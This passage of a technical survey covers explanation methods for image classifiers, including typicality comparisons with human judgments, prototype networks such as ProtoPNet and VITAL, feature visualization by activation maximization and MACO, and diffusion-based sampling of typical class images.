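The disagreements between people and the networks are more informative than the averages. People rated spotless yellow bananas as more typical than a greenish plantain or a spotted banana, while OverFeat rated them all about the same. People found bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, but OverFeat ranked them the other way round, possibly because the ImageNet training set has few bed pillows. For teapots, the correlation between GoogLeNet's ratings and people's was only 0.07.

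Filus and Domańska (2025), in *What is the doggest dog?*, extended the question to 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids. They developed three methods for finding the most and least typical members of everyday categories such as dog, bird and fish. One method depends on a random starting point, so the paper's code (2024) runs it 500 times for every network and category. They conclude that networks of different designs share much of their typicality ranking, and that this ranking largely agrees with human judgments.

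Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, found almost no agreement between image networks and people on how typical members of a category are. They collected at least 20 pictures of each member of 27 categories, such as robins and penguins for birds. For each network, they averaged the activations over a member's pictures and measured how close that average was to the category's centre. The mean correlation between this closeness and human typicality ranged from 0.015 to 0.146 across networks. Language models, given only the names, had correlations of up to 0.43.

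The human data may be part of the explanation. To measure typicality, Vemuri and colleagues asked 250 people to list as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, then scored each member by the share of people who named it. A common word comes to mind easily whatever the animal looks like. Lake and colleagues' participants looked at the pictures, which is a fairer comparison for a network that has only pixels. The choice of photographs also matters. In a pilot on birds with one random picture per species, Vemuri and colleagues got correlations from −0.25 to 0.47. None of this fully accounts for the conflict with Filus and Domańska, whose categories were also broad.

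People accept a prototype more easily when it matches their own judgment, but that match is poor evidence that the prototype is faithful to the network. The couch pillows illustrate well what OverFeat had learned about pillows, and a ranking that matched human taste would have hidden them.

### Classifiers that decide by comparing prototypes

All these methods choose examples for an existing classifier, and nothing guarantees that the classifier uses the chosen images. Another approach is to build a classifier that has to compare each new image with stored prototypes to reach a decision. The best-known design is ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network) from 2019, which Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) describe and examine in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

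ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. A prototype layer stores further vectors, ten per class in the original version. For each prototype, the layer finds the squared distance d to the nearest patch of the image and converts it into a similarity:

g = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at d = 0, 2.4 at d = 0.1, 0.69 at d = 1 and 0.1 at d = 10. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results for each class. For example, if a pelican class had one prototype for the beak and one for the neck, both with weight 1, distances of 0.1 and 1 would give it a score of about 3.1.

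Two extra terms in the training objective shape the prototypes. One pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Each prototype is a vector that corresponds to no picture until the projection step replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. One can then display that patch and claim that the network recognized a bird because part of it looks like the patch from a known bird.

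The claim is partly right by construction, because the similarities and weights produce the score, whereas a prototype chosen after training may play no part in it. But the patch vectors come from an ordinary deep network, so ProtoPNet shows that two patches are close in feature space but not what makes them close.

### Two patches that look alike only to the network

Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype from the class "Spotted Catbird", a green bird with a dotted pattern. ProtoPNet computed a high similarity between this prototype and a patch of a differently coloured bird from another class. A person who saw the prototype might expect the network to detect green feathers, but the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly on hue.

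To find which visual properties matter to a prototype, one method makes five altered versions of each image, with lower contrast, lower saturation, shifted hue, shapes warped along a wave, or fine texture smoothed away. It then measures how much less similar the same patch becomes to the prototype. A large fall in similarity means that the altered property matters. To describe a prototype in general, the method averages these falls over the training images. It gives more weight to images that resemble the prototype, because altering a picture without a beak doesn't show what matters to a beak prototype.

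The results often matched what a person would guess from looking at the prototype, so the annotations are most useful when the prototype's appearance is misleading. The annotations are coarse, since a high value for hue doesn't show which hue the network relies on. The alterations are also not perfectly separate, because warping a bird's outline distorts its plumage too.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) found further problems in a ProtoPNet that recognized 200 bird species with 75.9% accuracy. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, and two of the red-breasted merganser's prototypes showed background. When the researchers cropped a photograph to a grebe's head, two of the three most similar prototypes belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph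 by 25 degrees, one of the three was a patch of background from another class. In a second network, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

These individual cases don't establish how common such failures are. Some of the mismatches may come from how ProtoPNet displays a match. It enlarges a coarse map to draw a box around the matching patch, but each feature vector depends on a much larger region than the box. A more precise method for tracing the match back to pixels did not resolve whether the display causes the mismatches. For one merganser prototype whose box showed the back of the head, it highlighted the beak.

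Another response is to show people fewer prototypes. ProtoTree arranges the comparisons as a decision tree and needs only about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that its prototypes were less redundant, but that those near the top of the tree, which many classes share, often made little sense for any single class. Peng, He and Chen (2025) keep ten prototypes per class in *ProtoSolo* but count only the most similar one towards the decision. They report matching the accuracy of the best interpretable networks on birds and cars.

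This shortens the explanation but doesn't bring the model's measure of similarity closer to how people judge it, and ProtoSolo may even move it further away. ProtoSolo compares whole activation maps of single channels, and its formula takes the best match over all 64 channels without requiring the same channel in both images. A new bird could therefore match a prototype because a different feature is active in the same place. ProtoSolo also drops the projection step, which Peng and colleagues say lowers accuracy. They found that the prototypes still stay very close to real training features, but the image shown is only the nearest neighbour of the prototype the network uses.

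Recent work also applies prototypes to ordinary classifiers, as *EPIC* (2026) does for networks that are already trained. In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) cluster the patch vectors of a trained network into 32 groups and treat the centres as prototypes. They then follow these prototypes through saved stages of training and estimate how changes in the heatmap's emphasis on each one relate to changes in the network's confidence. On handwritten digits, the network separated 7 from 2 and 6 early, but took much longer to separate it from 1 and 9, which share many of its strokes. One prototype alternated between supporting 7 and supporting 2. Retraining on images altered to remove such ambiguous evidence reduced errors between the most confused classes by about 5 images for digits and 23 for small colour photographs. The gain is small, but the retraining tests the explanation,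 which displaying the prototypes alone would not do.

### Samples and exemplars

There is also a philosophical objection to using real images as explanations, based on Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification. According to this theory, an example both has a property and refers to it, making it stand out, as a paint company's colour card does for a shade of paint. The card also has a size and a shape, but customers know to ignore these.

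A photograph of a robin shows a reddish breast, a pose, a branch and particular lighting, and a viewer can't tell from it which of these an image classifier relies on. In one argument about prototypes, a cluttered example like this is called a sample. An exemplar is more like a field guide drawing, which emphasizes the marks that distinguish the species and leaves out the rest. Understanding a class includes being able to judge new cases, which requires knowing which features carry over. The argument's conclusion is that exemplars are better suited than samples to producing understanding, and that prototype sets mostly consist of samples. Synthesized images come closer to exemplars, because the optimizer adds little that doesn't raise the class score.

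Like top images, prototypes that all show striped animals on grass don't show whether the classifier responds to the stripes or the grass. A drawing of stripes alone, with a note that grass has no effect, would make this clear.

But somebody has to know that grass has no effect before making the drawing. A field-guide artist has years of experience with birds, while no one has comparable experience with a newly trained network. Anyone who drew an exemplar for the Spotted Catbird prototype from its appearance would probably have emphasized the green, making the drawing easy to interpret but wrong. Nauta and colleagues' annotations do turn a sample into something like an exemplar, but the knowledge in them comes from altering images and measuring the similarity, so how well an exemplar works depends on such measurements.

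A little evidence also suggests that plain photographs can be enough. In Kim and colleagues' pilot study, people assigned new animal pictures to the right group 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only and 55% with random pictures. Criticisms are atypical and often cluttered, so on a simple reading of the argument they should have made the task harder. A defender of the argument could reply that criticisms work as contrasts, which Elgin counts among the ways to make an example easier to interpret. But the study had only four participants, and its groups were real kinds of animal rather than a network's classes, so it can't show whether photographs help people predict a classifier's mistakes.

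Leaving things out can also lose useful information. A clean drawing of a bed pillow would have hidden OverFeat's preference for couch pillows, and a single drawing of a zebra from the side would omit the close-ups of heads.

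## Images optimized to maximize a neuron or a class score

Researchers can compute a new image that strongly activates a neuron when existing photographs don't show which feature it responds to. For example, if every striped animal in a collection stands on grass, ranking the photographs by how strongly they activate the neuron cannot show whether it responds to the stripes alone. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique of computing such images in 2009 as activation maximization, and many researchers now call it feature visualization.

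### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The procedure starts from random noise. Backpropagation calculates how the chosen activation a(x) would change with each pixel, and the program changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

x_new = x + ε ∇a(x)

Here ε is the step size. Unlike training, activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

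For the stripes-and-grass score s = 2x₁, the gradient is always (2, 0). If we start at (0.3, −0.5) and use a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.2 to the stripes and leaves the grass at −0.5. If we subtract half the squared length from the score, each step also shrinks the image by a tenth. After 20 of these steps, the image is (1.79, −0.06), close to the penalized score's maximum at (2, 0).

The same procedure works for any part of the network. *Feature Visualization* lists five common targets:

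| Target | What the optimizer maximizes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation of one filter at one position |
| Channel | Activations of one filter at all positions |
| Layer | Squares of all activations in a layer (the "DeepDream" pictures) |
| Class score | Output for the class before the softmax |
| Class probability | Output for the class after the softmax |

One can also combine targets. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

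Maximizing a class score usually gives a better picture than maximizing the class probability, perhaps because the probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall. In the earlier example with scores of 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 0 for sofa, the zebra probability rises by about 0.109 per point added to the zebra score and by 0.104 per point taken from the horse score. Gradient ascent on the probability therefore removes horse features almost as strongly as it adds zebra features.

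Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, suggest another cause. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, which is about 0.001 for noise and 1,000 classes, so the first steps hardly change the image. Taking the logarithm removes this factor:

∇log P(c) = ∇s_c − Σ_k P(k) ∇s_k

They report that the logarithm works well together with a learned model of images. *DEXTER* (2025), which generates its pictures with a diffusion model, also uses the logarithm for classes. But *Feature Visualization* found an equivalent trick no better than plain probabilities, so the small factor is probably not the whole problem. Maximizing a class score also may not show what distinguishes the class from similar ones. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two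 antelopes look alike.

### Noise and how to suppress it

Optimizing an image without further constraints fills it with fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. These patterns resemble those in adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly to change a network's answer.

*Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands the noise patterns, but that layers that skip positions seem to be an important part of the cause. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel in a row twice and the others once. In two dimensions, a pixel therefore contributes to one, two or four activations, which puts a checkerboard into the gradient. The patterns are also less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained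 Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). The noise thus partly shows what raises the activation, but it is fairly useless for understanding how the network responds to photographs, where such patterns hardly occur.

The earliest remedies penalize unnatural images. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues penalized the image's squared length, which discourages extreme pixel values. By 2015, other researchers had added total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and some blurred the image slightly at every optimization step. Both reduce noise but also weaken real edges, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

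Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The finest patterns alternate from one pixel to the next, so a one-pixel shift inverts them, and a pattern that raised the activation will then tend to lower it. Small changes are enough. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels, scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used random transformations for the same reason when it optimized images to match directions across many neurons.

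The third remedy changes which variables the optimizer adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. In the Fourier parameterization, the optimizer adjusts the strength of each wave relative to its usual strength in photographs. If a fine wave is usually a tenth as strong as a broad one, plain gradient ascent on these variables changes the fine wave 100 times more slowly for the same gradient. *Feature Visualization* also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training images and replaced them with three uncorrelated colour variables.

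This change of variables alters the optimizer's path but not the best possible image. The path matters if the optimizer stops early. In the toy example, we again maximize 2x₁ minus half the squared length, starting from (0, 0) but using uncorrelated variables in place of stripes and grass. The first step goes in the direction (2, 1.6), because stripes and grass usually occur together. With a step size of 0.1, the image is (1.05, 0.68) after 10 steps and (1.87, 0.13) after 100, so the grass appears early and then slowly fades. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimizer ran for 2,560 steps, and the pictures seemed to keep improving even when the number of steps grew exponentially, so they had probably not reached an optimum. But the variables used there remove only correlations between colours and between nearby pixels, so they would favour natural colours and smoothness more than grass.

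Two recent papers apply these techniques to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties on length and total variation with random transformations, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimizes in Fourier space.

### From weak priors to strong ones

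These remedies match only local properties of photographs. An image optimized for "bell pepper" may show shiny green skin, but on pieces of pepper scattered across the image. Either the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or adding another piece is the easiest way for the optimizer to raise the score.

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a learned prior to get more coherent pictures. They trained a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and then optimized the code instead of the pixels. The results look much more like photographs, but some of what they show may come from the generator instead of the classifier. As one piece of evidence that the classifier still matters, Nguyen and colleagues applied a generator trained on ordinary photographs to a classifier trained on images with swapped colour channels, and the pictures had the swapped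 colours. However, swapped colours are very conspicuous, and a generator could more easily add a plausible background that nobody would question.

*Feature Visualization* orders the methods by the strength of their priors, from unregularized optimization through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors to photographs from the dataset. Strong priors produce realistic images, but these can contain features that merely occur alongside the ones that raise the neuron's activation or the class score. Weak priors avoid these misleading correlations but produce images unlike those the network receives in use.

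We can calculate this trade-off in the toy example. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with some assumed correlation between stripes and grass, whose true correlation is 0.8. The table shows the optimal image, written as (stripes, grass), for the original classifier and for a second one that uses both features equally.

| Correlation assumed by the prior | Image for the score 2x₁ | Image for the score x₁ + x₂ |
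|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0.4 | (2, 0.8) | (1.4, 1.4) |
| 0.8 | (2, 1.6) | (1.8, 1.8) |

With the weakest prior, one image has no grass and the other has as much grass as stripes. With the most realistic prior, both images show stripes on grass, and a viewer would struggle to tell that only one classifier uses the grass. The distance between the two images falls from 1.41 to 0.28. Real photographs with a stripe value of 2 have an average grass value of 1.6.

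Even with a perfect prior, the optimum wouldn't be a typical image. Zhou and colleagues list this problem among the biases of activation maximization. Suppose each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image is an independent standard Gaussian number. The most probable image is all zeros, a uniform grey, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution is at a distance of about 388 from it and looks nothing like it. Sampling images instead of optimizing them avoids this problem, and diffusion models make sampling practical for realistic images.

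### Several pictures of one neuron

An optimizer normally produces one picture per target. Starting from different noise often doesn't help, because the runs tend to end in similar images. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, it records how strongly each pair of channels i and j in a layer is active in the same places:

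G_ij = Σ a_i a_j, summed over all positions

The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images. The optimizer maximizes this term together with the neuron's activation.

A single optimized picture can be misleading about what a neuron responds to. The picture for the dog-fur neuron described earlier, unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards. Adding the diversity term produces some pictures without eyes and one with edges that curve upwards, so the neuron requires neither eyes nor downward curves.

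The added features are less informative than the missing ones. *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the pictures to differ can create unrelated details, including eyes. An eye in one of the pictures may come from the diversity term, whereas a picture without eyes that still activates the neuron shows that eyes aren't necessary. The pictures can also vary in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responds to balls, they showed several types of ball but did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

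### MACO

Deeper networks need more and stronger random transformations. According to Fel and colleagues, the Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations are added. They found that images optimized for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer had, on average, far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Images optimized for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

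*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used a Fourier method to generate images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the transformer's use of attention across the whole image, but the method may instead work worse on that network, which complicates comparisons between networks.

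Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization), describes each wave by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which gives the position of its crests. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The fixed magnitudes keep fine waves from growing, so no penalty is necessary. MACO needs only two random changes at each step: added noise and a crop covering about a quarter of the image. It also averages the gradients over all steps and makes regions that mattered little in the optimization transparent.

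Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers. On average, these assigned the intended class to 64% of the MACO pictures optimized for a vision transformer, compared with 40% of those made with the older Fourier method. For pictures optimized for a ResNet, the figures were 91% and 38%.

MACO's improvement depends on the random changes as well as the fixed magnitudes. FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, with lower values meaning closer. On another transformer, MACO's pictures had an FID of 211 relative to photographs, and the older method's had 259. Without the random changes, MACO's FID rose to 325 and the older method's to 313. The random changes also lower the score that the optimizer reaches, so the more natural pictures maximize the class score less well. MACO's class score averaged 11.7 without crops, noise and transparency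 and 5.1 with all three.

In an experiment with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class neuron more. Images from older methods gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. Since the neurons stood for classes such as broccoli, participants may have needed only to recognize the object to make the right prediction. Fel and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding that photographs were more useful than optimized images.

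MACO gives the pictures of all classes the same frequency magnitudes, whether the class is a smooth lakeside or a chain-link fence. A regular pattern of stripes across the whole image needs extra energy at one frequency, which MACO can't add. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some features, including spurious ones, may show up only in pictures that depart from natural frequencies. A less constrained method would therefore be better for finding a faint regular watermark that the network has learned to use. MACO is still used for other purposes, such as picturing the neurons behind a prediction in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

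### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to match the distribution of activations that reference images produce inside the network, instead of maximizing a neuron or class score. The references are 50 random photographs with the class's label or, for a neuron inside the network, the image patches that activate it most.

For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations at all positions by size and averages the sorted lists over the references. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two references have the sorted activations (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 3, 7). The average is (0, 0.5, 2, 6). If the new image has activations of 3, 0, 4 and 4.5, their targets by rank are 0.5, 0, 2 and 6. The loss is the mean squared difference, which is 3.125 here. VITAL sums these losses over channels and several layers, and adds small penalties on total variation and length.

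This discourages the scattered pieces of pepper, because an image full of them has more high activations than a photograph does. But sorting the activations discards their positions, so the loss measures how much of each feature an image contains and not where it is. The method has trouble with complex scenes, and its images of the Persian cat and the husky had unrealistic structure.

A neuron's reference patches can also contain features that don't affect it, such as the grass in many patches with a bird's beak. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron, before matching the distributions. If a neuron is polysemantic, the researchers can first divide its patches into groups. MACO's picture for channel 485 of a ResNet-50 mixed burritos with dogs' bodies, while VITAL produced a separate picture of each.

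Görgün and colleagues compared pictures of ImageNet classes produced by four methods. One of them, DeepInversion, maximizes the class score and matches feature statistics. The table gives results for ResNet-50, along with CLIP's accuracy on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

| Pictures | Recognized by ResNet-50 | FID | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
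| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

MACO's 29.4% is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that other classifiers recognized about 91% of MACO's pictures for a ResNet. The two teams used different versions of the network, image sizes and optimizer settings. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, making MACO's pictures larger lowered the figure to 2.1%. Some of VITAL's lead may come from settings that didn't suit MACO.

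VITAL's low FID is also unsurprising, since FID compares feature statistics and VITAL optimizes them. CLIP provides a more independent test, but it measures only whether a picture looks like its class. A method that returned one of the reference photographs unchanged would score about 69% without explaining anything about the network. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures more often than the photographs (68.2% versus 64.8%).

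For 90 inner neurons, VITAL images were compared with photographs from the 50 that most activated each neuron. The VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly in about 56% of comparisons. The figure for MACO was 26%, which is surprising because MACO explicitly maximizes the activation.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part study with 58 volunteers. In the first part, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched a given class name. In the second, they rated how well pictures generated for inner neurons matched photographs that activate those neurons. In both parts, VITAL received far more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods. In the third, people described a picture without knowing its class, and the researchers used a language model to measure how similar the description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other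 methods, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The third part is the most convincing because the participants had no hint about what they should see. The design of the second part favours VITAL because it compares the pictures with highly activating photographs, the same kind of image that VITAL builds its pictures from. None of the three parts tests whether people can predict what the network will do.

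A second study, with 42 people, did test this, using partly covered photographs as in the MACO experiment. For class neurons, participants were right 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. For inner neurons, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The differences are small and the task is easy, since people who saw no optimized pictures in a pilot for the MACO experiment were right 83% of the time.

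### What the reference images contribute

When VITAL visualizes a class, its loss includes neither the class score nor the weights that compute it. The layers it matches come before those weights, so only the choice of reference images determines which class the optimizer depicts. Swapping the final weights for "zebra" and "sofa" would make the network classify zebras as sofas, but it would not change VITAL's image for "zebra".

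In the toy example, each feature has a single value per image, so sorting has no effect and the best match is the average of the references. If the references are the images that the classifier assigns to the class, the result is (1.53, 1.22), with plenty of grass. Other weights would give the same result as long as the references did not change. VITAL's class pictures therefore show what the class typically looks like more than which features raise the score.

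Tests by Görgün and colleagues show that the pictures depend heavily on the reference photographs. When the references were random photographs from any class, the pictures lost their coherence. When the researchers added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still recognized 99.9% of the pictures. The network's own accuracy is therefore a poor way to check whether a picture contains features from outside the class. When the researchers grouped the photographs of a class and used each group as references, the pictures varied with the group.

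The network still determines which properties of the references the optimizer has to reproduce. Matching only the early layers of ResNet-50 yields mostly colours and textures, and deeper layers add shape. A property of the photographs that changes no activation in the matched layers can't influence the picture. But VITAL will reproduce grass, for example, even if the network represents it but doesn't use it to identify the class.

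Relevance weighting restores the class weights. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture mainly showed the cap and the colour of the spores, whereas the unweighted picture also had a stem. They describe this as a trade-off between being easy for people to interpret and being faithful to the network's reasoning. The class pictures in the comparison above are unweighted.

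## Typical class appearance sampled with a generative model

An image that maximizes a class score may look unlike most images of that class. Suppose that 90% of zebra photographs are side views, which a classifier scores at 10, and 10% are close-ups of heads, which it scores at 12. An optimizer that searches all of these photographs returns a close-up. The distribution that defines typical appearance, p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z, has 55% side views and 45% close-ups at β = 1, and 77% side views and 23% close-ups at β = 0.5. No single image can show such a mixture, so researchers draw many samples using a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training photographs.

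### A sampler built from Bayes' rule

An early sampler of this kind was Plug and Play Generative Networks (2017), which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey. It splits the joint probability of an image x and a class y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The first factor is a model of natural images, and the second is the classifier's probability for the class. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to p(x | y), the distribution of images given the class. To draw from it, the sampler starts at a random point and repeats one step many times:

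x_new = x + ε₁ ∇log p(y | x) + ε₂ ∇log p(x) + noise

The first gradient moves the image towards the class, and the second moves it towards realistic images. The noise keeps the image from settling at a maximum. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier methods of activation maximization follow from this formula when the noise is removed. Setting ε₂ to 0 as well gives unregularized optimization, while using a Gaussian p(x) instead gives the penalty on squared length.

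For the stripes-and-grass classifier, the score 2x₁ can replace log p(y | x). Without noise, every run ends at (2, 1.6). With the correct noise variance, which is twice the step size, the samples spread out around that point, and about 95% have between 0 and 4 units of stripes. The 2017 method sets the three step sizes separately and leaves out a correction for taking steps of finite length, so its samples only approximate the intended distribution.

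The method changes a generator's input code instead of the pixels. It gets the gradient of the code's log-probability from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise. This works because the network's output minus its input points towards more probable codes. The resulting pictures were more varied than those from the generator method of 2016.

### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models also rely on removing noise, but from whole images. During training, a program adds anything from slight to overwhelming noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. At step t it has a noisy image x_t and an estimate x̂₀ of the clean image behind it. If x_t consists of √α times the clean image plus noise of variance 1 − α, the estimate gives the gradient that a sampler needs:

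∇log p_t(x_t) = (√α x̂₀ − x_t) / (1 − α)

Classifier guidance adds the classifier's gradient to each of these steps. An ordinary classifier, however, has learned only from clean photographs and gives unreliable scores to noisy ones. Training a second classifier on noisy images would produce pictures that reflect the second classifier instead of the original. EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues' sampler, computes the original classifier's score on x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image, and uses backpropagation to find how that score changes with x_t. After each ordinary denoising step, it adds a multiple of β ∇s(x̂₀).

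This is an approximation. The exact correction is the gradient of log E[exp(β s(x₀)) | x_t], which averages over the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Early in the process, a noisy image might turn into either a side view or a head. The estimate x̂₀ is then a blurred mixture of the two, which the classifier may score low even though it would score either clean image highly. In the toy case, where the score is linear and the images are Gaussian, the approximate and exact gradients are equal. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction yields the intended distribution, but they do not bound the approximation's error. Their experiments also departed from the formula by switching the guidance off whenever the score exceeded a cap.

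### Why this distribution and not a cutoff

The guidance strength β may look like an arbitrary setting, but the derivation by Zhou and colleagues gives it a meaning. Suppose we want images whose average score is at least m and whose distribution q is otherwise as close as possible to that of natural images, p. Write q_β for p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z. The logarithm of q_β/p is βs − log Z, so for any q

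KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[s] − log Z

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals q_β. The average score E_q[s] is at least m. Therefore

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z

If we choose β so that the average score under q_β is m, then q_β is the only distribution that reaches this lower bound. The average score rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the score, so only one β gives each attainable m. If natural images already have an average score of m or more, then β = 0 and q_β is the distribution of natural images.

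A hard cutoff instead requires every image to score above a threshold. The closest distribution to p is then p restricted to those images, and its divergence from p is minus the logarithm of their total probability under p. Showing the K highest-scoring photographs is a common use of such a cutoff, with the threshold just below the K-th score. A truncated distribution with average score m also meets the requirement in the derivation above, so the reweighted distribution with the same average is at least as close to p.

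Truncation also concentrates the sample just above the threshold. In the toy case, 57% of the images with a stripe value above 3 have a value below 3.25, compared with 16% under the reweighted distribution with the same average. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.1 removes 28% of the selected images, whereas reweighting to match the new average shifts about 4% of the probability.

Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in a toy model with two-dimensional points in place of images. The points came from four equally large Gaussian clusters, and the score ranged from 0 to 8 depending on a point's direction from the centre. The distances in the table are total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of points.

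| Average score | Method | Share of points above the cutoff that lie within 0.05 of it | Distance from p | Distance moved when the average rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cutoff | 1.0% | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Reweighting | 1.0% | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | Cutoff | 1.4% | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | Reweighting | 1.0% | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | Cutoff | 1.9% | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| 7 | Reweighting | 0.8% | 0.510 | 0.019 |

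Reweighting does as well or better throughout, but the pile-up near the cutoff is mild. One of the four clusters lies where the score is highest, so high scores aren't rare in this model. The effect should be stronger for features that few photographs contain.

A second toy test compared ways of drawing the samples, and EnergyDPS stayed closest to p. This result is less informative because EnergyDPS had exact gradients of p, while the optimizer it outperformed had a regularizer that only rewarded points for lying further up.

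Reweighting a collection of real photographs can't replace a generative model when the feature is rare. At the β that matches the cutoff of 3 in the toy case, the weights are so uneven that 50,000 photographs carry about as much information as a single independent sample. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring images. These images still suit someone who wants to know what activates a neuron most, and their bias matters only if a viewer takes them as typical.

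### Tests on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tried EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. DINOv3 has no class scores, so they instead used features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers. The results therefore support the sampling method but don't show what any classifier has learned about a class.

EnergyDPS was compared on 100 random features with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimizes a prompt for a text-to-image model. All three were tuned to activate each feature about as strongly as its top four ImageNet photographs did. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On another, EnergyDPS scored 6.78, DiffExplainer 6.75 and MACO 4.49. Neither measure takes DINOv3 into account, so the scores reflect only how good the pictures look.

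In a blinded study, four people saw four pictures per feature and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept. All four gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO. The difference was 0.13 to 0.42 points for three of them and 2.55 for the fourth, so one rater accounts for most of the advantage. A generator that draws recognizable objects would make even a wrong concept look clear.

Pictures from a range of activation strengths can reveal things about a feature that the strongest pictures miss. One feature's pictures showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings at high activations, but green court surfaces and line markings, often without a ball, at low activations.

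### Searching for words

*DEXTER* also uses a diffusion model, but it searches for a prompt instead of steering each denoising step. BERT, a language model, fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the result. The classifier then scores the image. The method trains only a few vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT fills in. It updates them by backpropagating through the classifier, the image generator and the language model.

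The gradient is very weak after such a long path. DEXTER therefore stores, for each blank, the word with the best average result so far, and also trains the vectors to make BERT predict that word. This addition raised the average share of pictures that activated the intended class from about 12% to 75%. A vision-language model then captions 50 pictures for a class and uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's possible biases.

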